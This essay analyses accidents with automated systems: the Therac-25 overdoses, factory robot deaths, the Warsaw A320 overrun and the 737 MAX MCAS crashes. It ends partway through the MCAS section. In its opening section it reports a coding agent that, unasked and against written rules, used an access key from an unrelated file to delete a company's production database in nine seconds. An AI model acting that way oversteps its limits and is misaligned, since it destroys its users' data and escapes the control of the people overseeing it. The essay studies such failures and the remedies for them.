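# Accidents with automated and machine-learned systems: how much is due to the model, the automation and the missing oversight

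## The question and the terms needed to answer it

An automated system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person performing each step. Many now contain machine-learned components, whose behaviour engineers fit to data instead of writing as rules. Automated systems drive cars, run software infrastructure and assist in medicine, and a wrong output can injure people or destroy property.

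On 24 April 2026 a coding agent, a language model that writes code and runs commands by itself to complete a task, deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation software for car-rental businesses. The agent was working on a routine job in a test environment and used an access key from a file unrelated to that job. The company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds and that no step required a person's approval.

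Three things went wrong in the PocketOS deletion. The model produced a command that nobody had asked for, the agent's key gave it access to far more than the job required, and nobody was in a position to stop the command. Each problem points to a different remedy: a better model, a key with narrower access, or requiring a person to approve the command first.

### Effectors

A single short request deleted the database. If the model had printed the request in a chat window, a programmer could have read it and decided not to run it. It did damage because the agent sent it, with a valid key, to Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database. Mahmoud Abdelwahab explained on the company's behalf, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that Railway's API carried out the request as it would have for any script.

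An effector is the part of a system through which it changes the world. Brakes, motors and robot arms are physical effectors. Trading orders and commands that delete data are networked effectors, and they usually depend on a credential, which is a key or token that lets software act on another computer system. Mass and reach limit a physical effector, so a car can only hit what is in or near its path. A networked effector can act on any system its credential gives it access to, however far away. Unlike a death, the loss of data can be reversed if a copy survives.

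A model's error rate is therefore a poor guide to the harm the model may do. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), a book on safety engineering, gives the example of a gun that may be safe to fire in an empty desert but is not safe in a crowded shopping mall, though it is equally reliable in both places. Similarly, a language model that gets one command in ten thousand wrong has the same error rate whether its output goes to a screen or to a live server.

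Text on a screen can still hurt someone if people act on it without checking. A hospital program that marks suspected bleeding on a brain scan cannot physically act on the patient, and a radiologist or emergency doctor decides what to do about the mark. If the hospital lets the program sort patients automatically, or if doctors follow its marks without question, its output affects care much more directly. Engineers use the term "authority" for how much a system can do before a person or a limit stops it.

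### Programmed automation and machine-learned components

Programmed automation follows rules that people wrote, and it can go badly wrong while following them. Airliners slow down after landing partly by using thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Deploying them in the air is dangerous, so designers have the software block them until the aircraft is on the ground. The software infers this from signs such as the weight on the wheels and how fast they spin (Leveson and Thomas, 2018, *STPA Handbook*).

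In September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw on a wet runway. Its wheels skimmed over the water, so the software did not detect the landing, and for nine seconds the pilots could not get reverse thrust. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway. Two people died and 51 were seriously injured. Thomas (2018) noted in lecture slides that the software had operated exactly as designed. Engineers could still find the flaw because it was a number in a rule. Airbus lowered the weight threshold for detecting a landing from 6.3 tons to 2 tons.

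A machine-learned component has no such number for an engineer to correct. Its developers choose a set of examples and a measure of success, and a training procedure adjusts the component's internal values until its outputs score well. A large language model has billions of these values. Developers use this method when nobody can write the rule themselves, such as a rule for identifying a pedestrian from the pixels in an image.

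The examples and the measure of success thus take the place of a written specification, and an error in them can go unnoticed. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that American health providers used to select patients for extra care. Its developers used the past cost of a patient's treatment to estimate how ill the patient was. Black patients had spent less than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though the developers had been explicitly concerned about bias.

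Unfamiliar inputs are a further difficulty. Tests show how a component behaves under conditions the testers thought of, such as fog for a car's vision system, and Kroll and colleagues point out that the results are only as good as that foresight. The Warsaw accident shows that programmed automation has the same weakness. But an engineer who thinks of a wet runway can work out from the landing rule what the automation will do there, while with a learned component the engineer usually has to test the case. Conditions may also move away from the training data after release, so that performance declines with no change to the software. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, count this "model drift" among the main problems for anyone who supervises such systems.

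Repairs are hard to verify because retraining changes many of a model's values at once. A model that now handles a case it used to fail may mishandle one it used to get right. Developers check for this by running large sets of test cases, which can reveal new errors but cannot prove that there are none. Even an excellent test score applies only to the model and does not establish that the car or hospital using it is safe.

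### Accidents as failures of control

No part broke at Warsaw, and Leveson explains such accidents by treating safety as a problem of control. She describes it with a loop that engineers use for both thermostats and chemical plants. A controller, which may be a person, a program or a learned component, sends commands to an actuator, or effector. The actuator changes a process, such as the descent of a spacecraft. Sensors measure the process and return the measurements to the controller as feedback, which it uses to choose its next command.

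To control a process, a controller needs a goal, ways to affect and observe the process, and a model of it. "Model" here means the controller's picture of the process's current state and how it will respond. A person at the controls needs one as much as a computer does. The Mars Polar Lander was lost because its software's model was wrong. The software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown, but the touchdown sensors produced a false signal when the landing legs unfolded. Engineers expected this effect, but nobody had included it in the software's requirements, so the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

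Delay can also cause a controller to fail. An actuator may respond late, the process may take time to change, and sensors may report only at intervals, so a command can take effect after the situation it was meant for has passed.

The organisations that build and operate machines have similar loops. Managers control engineers and operators through rules, budgets and reports, and regulators control companies. *Engineering a Safer World* attributes inadequate control at any of these levels to a necessary limit that nobody set, a bad command, a good command that was not carried out, or feedback that was missing or ignored. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* was lost in 1986, engineers had raised concerns about how its rubber seals behaved in cold weather, and seals had been damaged on earlier flights. The managers who approved the launch did not act on those warnings.

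This scheme defines accidents as the result of inadequate control, so the diagnosis fits every accident and cannot by itself establish whether a better model would have made more difference than a tighter limit or a more attentive person. It also does not settle whether accidents with AI are simply ordinary system accidents, as Kroll and colleagues hold.

### Constraints

A constraint is anything that limits what a system can do, regardless of what its controller commands. An instruction is not a constraint in this sense. The PocketOS agent ran a destructive operation despite written rules against doing so. Crane concluded from this that system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a language model, are "advisory, not enforcing".

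Leveson distinguishes passive constraints, which protect simply by being present, from active ones, which must detect a danger and respond in time. For example, if the circuit for a high-voltage outlet runs through the door in front of it, opening the door cuts the power. A designer could instead use a sensor and a computer to switch off the power, but the sensor, the program and the switch can each fail. Designers often have good reasons to choose active protection, such as lower weight or the ability to work at a distance. The lock on the thrust reversers was active, and at Warsaw it stayed engaged when it should have released.

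| Constraint | How it works | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Interlock | Blocks an action unless a safe condition holds | The sensor misreads the condition, or the designer chose the wrong condition |
| Cap on authority | Sets a maximum force, speed or sum of money | Harm below the maximum |
| Narrow permission | Confines a credential to certain data or operations | A wrong action within the permitted area |
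| Rate limit | Restricts how many actions the system can take in a given time | A single ruinous action |
| Staged release | Sends a change to a few machines or users before the rest | A fault too rare to show up among the few |
| Reversibility | Keeps the earlier state recoverable for some time | Injury, and any loss that occurs before someone undoes the action |

Software companies can add most of these cheaply, but they have to think of it. Materials and distances imposed many limits on mechanical equipment without anyone having to design them, whereas a cloud service has only the limits its programmers give it. Railway already sold its customers a 48-hour period to undo a deletion, but only if a person made the deletion on the company's website. The interface for programs had no such delay until after the PocketOS accident, when Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced one. Abdelwahab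 also describes keys that cover just one project, but the key in this accident covered the customer's entire account.

### Oversight

Oversight means people who watch a system and have the information, time and power to correct it, together with the organisation that makes this possible. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk AI systems. Gaube and colleagues stress that oversight must be deliberate, with someone assigning the role and training people for it. An overseer must understand enough to see that something is wrong and have enough control to correct it. If an organisation makes a person responsible without ensuring both, it has only the appearance of human control.

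A person may approve each action before it happens. This works even against a very fast system, because the system has to wait, but it gives up much of the speed that made automation attractive. (The enforced wait is a constraint, and the person's judgement during it is oversight.) Alternatively, a person may watch the system run and step in when necessary, as a test driver does in an automated car. Whether this works depends on how quickly trouble develops and what the person can perceive. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the operators' signal for a valve's position showed only whether the valve had power, and the valve had not moved. Finally, a person may review results afterwards, for example by checking a hospital model's diagnoses over several weeks for signs of drift. This comes too late for patients already harmed, but it can protect later ones. The accident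 at PocketOS took nine seconds from start to finish, so only approval in advance had a realistic chance of preventing it.

SAE International's engineering standard *J3016* (2021) defines the scale usually used for cars to state who watches and who acts, with six levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, while the driver watches the road, supervises the system and takes over whenever necessary. At Level 4, the system does all the driving within set conditions, such as a particular area, and if it cannot continue, it brings the car to a safe state without a person having to take over.

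In an accident, these levels differ in the fallback, meaning what the system does, or who takes over, when it cannot continue normally. At Level 2 the fallback is the driver. *J3016* assigns levels according to the system's design and the instructions to the user, not how well the car drives, so an observer cannot determine a car's level by watching it drive. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* points out that an advanced Level 2 car might be indistinguishable in practice from a driverless taxi and remain at Level 2 because its manufacturer says that a human supervisor is responsible for safety. That statement assigns responsibility but does not establish that a person can do the job, which has to be tested by experiment.

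### Four questions for each accident

To separate the contributions of the model, the automation and the missing oversight, one can ask of any accident what would have happened had one element been different:

1. Would a correct output have prevented the harm?
2. Would a hard limit have prevented it despite the wrong output?
3. Could a person with the time and information available have stopped it?
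4. Could programmed automation have done the same?

"Correct" has to mean right for the situation, because if it meant only "in line with the specification", the software at Warsaw would count as faultless. A limit counts only if the designers could reasonably have set it beforehand and the system could still have done its work. Otherwise, keeping a car from moving at all would count as a limit that prevents collisions. For the person, the test is what an ordinary operator could have noticed and done in the seconds available with the displays provided, since an ideally alert operator with hindsight would prevent nearly every accident.

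Comparing the system with programmed automation helps determine whether machine learning was essential to the accident. A faulty clean-up script with the same key could have erased the PocketOS database just as fast. But a script would have been less likely to go from a failed login in a test environment to deleting live data, because somebody would have had to write that step. So even where programmed rules could have caused the same harm, machine learning may have made it more likely, or caused it in a way that nobody thought to block.

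Several answers can be "yes" at once, and then there is no sensible way to divide the blame into percentages. If a correct output and a hard limit would each have prevented the harm on its own, the choice between them depends on cost and on which is easier to verify. A limit is often easier to verify than a model.

At Warsaw, if the software had correctly judged that the aircraft had landed, the pilots would have had reverse thrust earlier and might have stayed on the runway. Another hard limit would not have helped, because an existing one delayed the reversers, and Airbus's remedy was to loosen it. The pilots were present, trained and trying to slow the aircraft, but the software gave them no way to override the limit in time. Programmed automation could certainly have caused this crash, since nothing on board that caused it had been learned from data.

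## Machines with and without physical guards: the Therac-25 and factory robots

Unlike the aircraft at Warsaw, where an interlock blocked an action the pilots needed, the Therac-25 had too few interlocks. The manufacturer of this computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation left out hardware interlocks that earlier machines had and relied on software instead. The machine is known to have given six people massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson, in *Medical Devices*, notes that no authority officially investigated these accidents. The fullest account is Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), based on lawsuits and the files of American and Canadian regulators.

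### How the Therac-25 worked

The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with a beam of accelerated electrons and deeper ones with X-rays, which it produced by firing the electrons at a target. A turntable put different equipment in the beam's path for each mode. In electron mode, magnets spread a fairly weak beam over the treatment area. In X-ray mode, a cone-shaped filter evened out the beam and absorbed so much of it that the electron current had to be about 100 times as strong. In a third position, the turntable held a mirror and a light for lining up the patient, and the beam was supposed to stay off.

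The main hazard was that the machine could produce the X-ray current when the turntable was not in the X-ray position, exposing the patient to the beam without the target and filter in between.

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) had built two earlier models, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, with a French company. Both added a computer to a machine that could already run without one, and both kept its hardware interlocks. AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the start and decided not to duplicate all of those interlocks. A single programmer wrote the software over several years, starting from Therac-6 code. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, yet it gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of one in a hundred billion without justifying the number.

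### The editing fault

On 21 March 1986 an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed the return key to keep the other entries. The screen showed that the beam was ready, and she turned it on. The machine stopped almost immediately and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose of 6 units, out of the 202 she had requested. She pressed "P" to proceed, as operators normally did after such a pause.

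The program ran several tasks at once, which exchanged information through shared variables. One task had read the original "x" and prepared the beam for X-rays. It then spent about eight seconds setting a group of magnets. It should have checked for edits throughout this time, but a coding error limited the check to the first of several waiting periods. The operator finished her correction within the eight seconds, so this task did not detect it. Another task read the corrected entry and moved the turntable to the electron position. The software apparently had no check that compared the two settings. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on the order in which separate processes finish.

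Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), delivered in less than a second over an area of about one centimetre. A normal treatment is about 200 rads. The beam was too strong for the instruments that measured the dose, so they gave a low reading and the screen showed an underdose. The patient was getting up to find help when the operator pressed "P" and the beam came on again. He died of complications five months later.

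The operator had little reason to suspect an overdose. The manual did not explain the malfunction codes, and an AECL technician later testified that the code she saw meant a dose either too high or too low. Stops were common. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and operators could restart the machine with a single key up to five times in a row. The operator testified that her training had led her to believe an overdose was virtually impossible. She sat outside the shielded room, and neither the video monitor nor the intercom worked that day.

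Three weeks later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died on 1 May. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and worked with the operator until they could reproduce the malfunction. He had to practise before he could type fast enough to trigger it at will. AECL's engineers could reproduce it only after he told them that the typing had to be fast.

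### The counter fault

An overdose at Yakima, Washington, in January 1987 had a different cause. While the machine was being set up for treatment, the program repeatedly ran a routine that added one to a variable. If the variable was not zero, another routine checked the turntable's position. The variable was stored in one byte, which can hold numbers only up to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check.

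The operator gave the "set" command at such a moment, while the turntable was still in the position for lining up the patient, and the beam came on at full energy. AECL's measurements suggest that the patient received 8,000 to 10,000 rads over two attempts, instead of the 86 prescribed. AECL corrected the fault by giving the variable a fixed value instead of adding to it.

### The manufacturer's denials

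Correct software would have prevented the two overdoses at Tyler and the one at Yakima in 1987. Nobody can now establish which errors caused the other three. The operators could not have prevented the first burst of radiation in any of these accidents, since it was over before they could react. A working intercom might have spared the first Tyler patient the second burst.

AECL had much more time. In June 1985 a woman in Marietta, Georgia, suffered a severe radiation burn, and the hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could produce an electron beam without spreading it. AECL's engineers replied three days later that this was impossible. In July a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, received an overdose. AECL could not reproduce the failure but blamed a small switch that sensed the turntable's position. The company changed the switch arrangement and told hospitals that safety had improved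 by a factor of at least 100,000.

When a patient at Yakima developed an unexplained burn after treatment in December 1985, the staff discounted an overdose partly because of this figure. AECL wrote to them in February 1986 that the machine could not have caused the injury and that apparently no similar cases had occurred. The first Tyler accident followed less than a month later. Kroll and colleagues cite the Therac-25 as a case in which overconfidence in a design led people to discount reports of accidents.

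In September 1985, a consultant for the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent device to verify the turntable's position. Canada's radiation regulator asked for one in November, but AECL did not install it. Such a device would have directly addressed the Yakima accident of 1987. It might not have helped at Tyler, where the turntable's position matched the corrected entry but the beam was wrong. Guarding against that error required a limit on the beam itself.

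### The Therac-20 as a comparison

The Therac-20 had the same editing fault as the Therac-25, because AECL had reused some of the older machine's routines in the newer one. Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, had noticed that fuses and breakers on his Therac-20 tripped whenever a new class of students began to use it. This could happen three times a week and then not at all for months. After the Tyler accidents, he experimented with the console and found that certain sequences of edits coincided with the blown fuses. Students made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways, which set off the fault. No patient was hurt, because independent circuits monitored the spreading of the beam and kept the beam from turning on.

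The Therac-20 and Therac-25 offer something close to a controlled comparison. Both machines gave the same kind of treatment and shared a software error, which people triggered on both. The error blew a fuse on the Therac-20, which had independent hardware protection, but killed two people on the Therac-25, which did not. Borger's observations also rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that Therac-20 operators never typed the dangerous sequence.

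The comparison between the machines is still not an experiment, because they also differed in energy, accelerator design and how much of the safety work the software did. It covers only the editing fault, so it provides no direct evidence about the counter fault or the three unexplained overdoses. The protective circuits also hid the error. Staff at Chicago had dealt with blown fuses ever since the centre acquired its machine, yet AECL reused the code without anyone learning from them. Repeated interlock trips can warn of a fault only if somebody investigates them.

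AECL's first remedy was a letter in April 1986 telling hospitals to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape the key's switch open. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected the letter because it described neither the defect nor the danger. After the second Yakima accident, the American and Canadian regulators had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine treatment with the machine until August 1987. One FDA official wrote in a memo that the agency could not possibly find every way the software might fail.

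The final plan of July 1987 corrected the two known errors and added a separate sensor for the turntable and a circuit, independent of the software, that shut off the beam after one abnormal pulse. After any problem with the dose, the operator now had to re-enter the whole prescription. Leveson and Turner's list of known overdoses, published in 1993, contains none after January 1987. The Therac-25 had no learned component, so programmed automation was enough to cause all of these injuries.

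### Deaths around factory robots

The number of factory robots has since reached five million, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026). Most industrial robots cannot sense their surroundings, according to Murashov et al. An arm that moves car parts can easily kill a person, so factories have traditionally kept robots in fenced cells. A door interlock stops the robot when someone enters, and workers are supposed to put a lock and a tag on the machine so that nobody can restart it while they are inside, a procedure called lockout/tagout.

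To study the deaths that occur anyway, Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the accident descriptions in a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then read each match. He found 41 deaths in 26 years:

| Feature of the accident | Deaths | Share of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| The robot was stationary | 34 | 83% |
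| The robot struck the person while moving under its own power | 32 | 78% |
| The description mentioned maintenance | 24 | 59% |

Seventeen of the descriptions specified the maintenance work, and in twelve of those the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. The true share of maintenance deaths may be higher than 59%, because some descriptions were very short. The total is also uncertain, because "robot" has no agreed definition. Researchers at the same institute had earlier identified 61 deaths for the shorter period from 1992 to 2015, as reported in Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017).

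Layne's figures do not show how often a guard was open or bypassed, and only about a quarter of the descriptions mention a cell, cage or light curtain. But maintenance usually takes a worker inside the guarded area, and reports on individual accidents show how the protection then fails. Michigan State University describes a worker who entered a cell to clean sensors without locking out the robot. The barrier had a gap beside the control panel, and the gate had a faulty key system and no interlock of its own. In Alabama in 2016, Regina Elsea and three colleagues entered a robot station to clear a sensor fault, and the robot restarted and crushed her, according to ISHN's *Temp worker crushed to death by robot*.

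A door interlock also cannot detect which side of the door a person is on. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* repeats an official description of a 2019 accident in which a worker entered a machine to examine a laser and closed the interlocked door. The robotic arm then struck the worker.

### The death of Wanda Holbrook

A robot killed Wanda Holbrook, a maintenance technician at a trailer hitch plant in Ionia, Michigan, on 7 July 2015. Her husband sued, and some newspapers repeated the lawsuit's version of events, as in IBTimes UK's *'Rogue robot' blamed for crushing human colleague to death at Michigan factory*. *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan, 2021) gives the sequence of events that both sides considered most likely, which does not involve a rogue robot.

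The assembly line had six enclosed zones, with walls between them that could rise and fall. To enter a zone, a worker pressed a button outside its door, which stopped the robots in that zone and raised the walls around it, and then waited for a green light. The other zones kept working. Zones 130, 140 and 150 were neighbours. Robots in zone 130 placed hitches in fixtures in zone 140, where other robots welded them, and a robot in zone 150 took the welded hitches out.

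1. The robot from zone 150 reached over the lowered wall for a hitch that was out of line, could not pull it free and stopped, stretched across the wall.
2. Holbrook entered zone 150 and found the fault. To fix it, she had to guide the robot by hand from inside zone 140.
3. The procedure was to leave, walk to the door of zone 140 and request entry there. She climbed over the wall instead. It had not risen because the robot was lying across it, and its top was only 37 inches above a platform on her side.
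4. Zone 140 therefore still had power, and the wall on its far side, towards zone 130, stayed down.
5. After she had moved the stuck robot, the sensors in zone 140 apparently registered an empty fixture, although it still held a hitch. A shift of four millimetres was enough to cause this error.
6. A robot from zone 130 brought in a new hitch and crushed her head against the one already there.

A correct sensor reading would have kept the robot out at that moment, but zone 140 would still have been unsafe, because the robot would have entered if the fixture had really been empty. Nobody who could have stopped the line was watching, and the control panel she carried was for the robot from zone 150. A co-worker found her shortly afterwards.

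State inspectors concluded that a lockout device could have halted the machine, and they proposed a $7,000 fine, according to CBS News' *Company faces fine over worker's death by robot*. But a lock on the door the worker used would have shut down only zone 150. She had avoided walking around to the separate door for zone 140, where she would have had to go to shut that zone down.

A hard limit would have worked and needed no new equipment. Within hours of her death, the plant reprogrammed the line so that opening any door stopped all the zones involved. This reduces production whenever someone goes in to fix a fault, which is presumably why the builder had divided the line. The new program protects a worker who climbs the same wall, as long as she entered through a door.

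The builder, Prodomax, argued that it could not have foreseen such behaviour. The judge disagreed, because Prodomax's own engineering manager had testified that the walls were there partly to stop people from climbing between zones. She did not decide whether the design was defective, and she accepted that the line may have been as safe as anyone could reasonably expect. As with the Therac-25, ordinary programmed automation was enough for the accident to happen.

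Guarding seems to have worked fairly well across the industry. Layne found between seven and nine deaths in each period of about five years, while yearly installations of robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) identified 1,076 injury claims, and the number of claims fell by 51% over the twenty years. About 85% involved no more than a week off work, and many were for back strains or falls. The researchers think that better safety standards may explain part of the decline. They did not know how many robots were in use, so they could not calculate a rate of claims per robot.

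### Speed and force limits in place of fences

Many newer robots share a workspace with people, so they cannot be fenced off and need other protection. One method is to monitor the distance to the nearest person and slow or stop the robot before contact. If a person walks at 1.6 metres per second and the robot needs half a second to detect this and stop, the person covers 0.8 metres before it stops. The robot must react at a greater distance than that, with an allowance for its own movement. The other method is to allow contact but limit its force. Slowing the arm helps because its energy grows with the square of its speed, so halving the speed leaves a quarter of the energy.

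Unlike a fence, which is passive, these limits depend on sensors, software and brakes. The risk of injury also depends on what the robot is holding, since a push that is harmless from a padded gripper can cause a serious wound if the gripper holds a blade.

ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, received its first major revision since 2011 in early 2025. Roberta Nelson Shea (2025) explains in *Warning! Explicit Content* that a robot cell does not need a fence, because scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions can protect people instead. The old version required only a few such functions from the robot, and the new one requires more than 20. Shea, who works for the manufacturer Universal Robots, expects that every manufacturer will need to make changes to comply before the old version lapses, probably in spring 2027. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists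 other changes, including a test for the maximum force of one class of robots, cybersecurity requirements, and rules for shared workspaces that were previously in a separate document.

The standard's second part applies to complete installations such as the line in Ionia. According to ISO (2025), it covers misuse that the company assembling the installation can reasonably foresee, which was the point in dispute in the Holbrook case. It does not cover robots on mobile platforms, medical robots or service robots in places open to the public.

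Evidence on whether the new methods prevent injuries is weak. Suresh and colleagues classed three quarters of the Ohio claims as involving people working together with a robot, but they could determine whether the robot was in a cage in only 486 claims, fewer than half of the total. In 336 of those, it was not. Nobody knows how many hours people spent near each type of robot, so these counts do not show that uncaged robots are more dangerous. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024), an analysis of 77 accidents in federal reports of severe injuries from 2015 to 2022, found that stationary robots mainly caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. It recommends guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual hands and feet.

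### Robots with learned controllers

There is almost no evidence on injuries from robots whose movements come from a learned controller. The three American datasets end in 2017, 2020 and 2022, and the Ohio study, though published in March 2026, has no category for learned control. These records would not distinguish an accident with such a robot from any other robot accident.

The type of controller should make little difference to safety when a robot arm is behind a closed fence. The same is true when force or speed is capped independently of the learned component, as the Therac-20's beam circuits were independent of its software. It is harder to protect people from humanoid robots this way, because cutting the power makes most fixed arms safe but may cause a two-legged robot to fall on someone.

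Manufacturers are nevertheless bringing humanoids closer to workers. In September 2026 Agility Robotics presented one for use close to people, which Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) called a milestone for the industry. The same month, a robot made by Unitree kicked out during a test in China and narrowly missed an engineer's face, according to *Ρομπότ εκτός ελέγχου ρίχνει κλωτσιές σε μηχανικό σε δοκιμαστική λειτουργία* (2026) on the Greek news site iefimerida.gr. The cause has not been established, so the incident is not evidence against learned control, but it does show that an engineer was standing within reach of a powered robot.

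## The Boeing 737 MAX: programmed automation with too much authority

The Boeing 737 MAX is a passenger jet that entered service in May 2017. Two of them crashed within five months of each other, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a false sensor reading. MCAS was programmed automation, with no learned component. Passengers cannot be fenced off from an aircraft the way workers can be from a factory robot, so their safety depended on limits in the software and on the two pilots.

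### How MCAS worked

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. Boeing found that they tended to push the nose further up when the aircraft was already flying at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Boeing changed the aircraft's shape slightly and added MCAS to counter the upward push, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a September 2019 report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator.

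MCAS acted on the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots adjust its angle, which is called trimming, so that the aircraft holds its course without constant force on the control column. They normally do this with electric switches on the control wheel but can also turn a large wheel by hand. MCAS worked only when the autopilot was off and the flaps, the wing surfaces extended for take-off and landing, were fully retracted. If the angle of attack then passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser to lower the nose.

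The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side, but MCAS took its input from only one of them, as the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) points out. One false reading was therefore enough to activate it.

Boeing first designed MCAS for fairly high speeds and extended it to low speeds in March 2016. Air pushes less strongly on the tail at low speed, so the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) describes a nine-second activation that moved the stabiliser from 4.6 units to 2.1, on a scale where 4 is neutral and 0 is the nose-down limit. A second activation of the same size would have reached that limit.

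MCAS could move the stabiliser only a limited amount in each activation, but there was no limit on the total over repeated activations. The pilots could interrupt or reverse the movement with their trim switches. If the sensor reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. If a pilot reversed only part of each movement, the aircraft's nose-down trim increased with every cycle.

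Two cutout switches in the cockpit could stop this by disconnecting the stabiliser's electric motor. They also disabled the pilots' electric trim, leaving only the hand wheel.

### Lion Air flight 610

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX that had been showing faulty speed and altitude readings. The refurbished replacement read 21 degrees too high, and the installation test did not reveal the error. On the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit's spare seat recognised the problem and told the crew to use the cutout switches. They trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

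After landing, the captain reported several warnings but did not mention the cutout switches or the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The next crew therefore lacked the most useful information about their aircraft.

Flight 610 took off from Jakarta the following morning, and the recorders show this sequence in local time:

- **06:20.** The captain's stick shaker started as the nose lifted and continued for most of the flight. The two pilots' displays disagreed about speed and then about altitude, and the first officer had to ask air traffic control how high they were.
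- **06:22.** The crew retracted the flaps, and the software lowered the nose for ten seconds. The captain trimmed back and had the flaps extended again, which kept MCAS off for almost three minutes.
- **06:24.** The first officer could not find the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which the captain had asked for.
- **06:25.** The flaps went up again, and MCAS resumed. It activated more than 20 times in the next six minutes. The captain countered it each time, while the first officer read the checklist and answered the controllers' instructions to change heading.
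- **06:30.** The captain asked the first officer to take over. The first officer trimmed back too briefly. An activation took the stabiliser from 5.4 units to 3.4, and he held the switch for only one second.
- **06:31.** When the first officer said that the aircraft was flying down, the captain, who was talking to a controller, answered that it was OK. The stabiliser reached 0.3 units while the first officer pulled on the column with a force of 93 pounds. The recording ended at 06:31:54.

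All 189 people on board died. The captain had kept the aircraft flying for minutes by using the trim to reverse nearly everything MCAS did, but neither pilot identified the stabiliser as the problem. The aircraft became uncontrollable within about a minute of the other pilot taking over.

### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

In November 2018 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive warning pilots that a false angle-of-attack reading could cause repeated nose-down trim. It told them to use the cutout switches and leave them in that position for the rest of the flight. Ethiopian Airlines added the directive to its flight manual. Its flight 302 left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 with 157 people on board. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau reconstructed what happened, in Universal Time:

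| Time | Aircraft and software | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 05:38:44 | The left sensor's reading jumps to 74.5 degrees, while the right one stays near 15. The left stick shaker starts. | The captain tries to engage the autopilot. It works on the third attempt, for about half a minute. |
| 05:40:00 | The flaps are up, and MCAS lowers the nose for nine seconds. | The captain pulls with about 90 pounds of force, then trims nose-up for two seconds. |
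| 05:40:22 | MCAS activates again. | The captain trims for nine seconds. The first officer suggests the cutout switches, and the captain agrees. |
| 05:40:43 | MCAS sends a third command, but the stabiliser does not move because the motor has no power. | Both pilots pull on the column. |
| 05:41:21 | The speed passes the permitted maximum of 340 knots, and another alarm starts. | Half a minute later, the first officer tries to trim by hand and says it is not working. |
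| 05:43:11 | The electric motor has power again. | The crew have apparently reset the cutout switches. They trim nose-up twice, very briefly. |
| 05:43:21 | MCAS lowers the nose for five seconds, taking the stabiliser from 2.3 units to 1. | The pilots pull but cannot stop the dive. |
| 05:43:44 | The recording ends. | |

The crew had used the cutout switches about 38 seconds after MCAS first activated. By then the stabiliser had moved from the 5.6 units set for take-off to 2.3 units, and it stayed there. The engines remained near take-off power, and the aircraft kept accelerating. The false reading had also stopped the automatic throttle from receiving valid commands, and the crew received no explicit alert about this. Higher speed increases the force of the air on the stabiliser, which probably explains why the first officer could not turn the hand wheel.

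Shortly before the electric trim came back on, the captain said that pulling on the column was not enough. Restoring power allowed both the pilots and MCAS to use the electric trim again. The pilots trimmed too little in the ten seconds before MCAS activated.

### Boeing's assumption about pilots

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it should not, and classified this as a "major" hazard, the second-lowest of four grades, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The grade determined how strict the design's safety requirements were.

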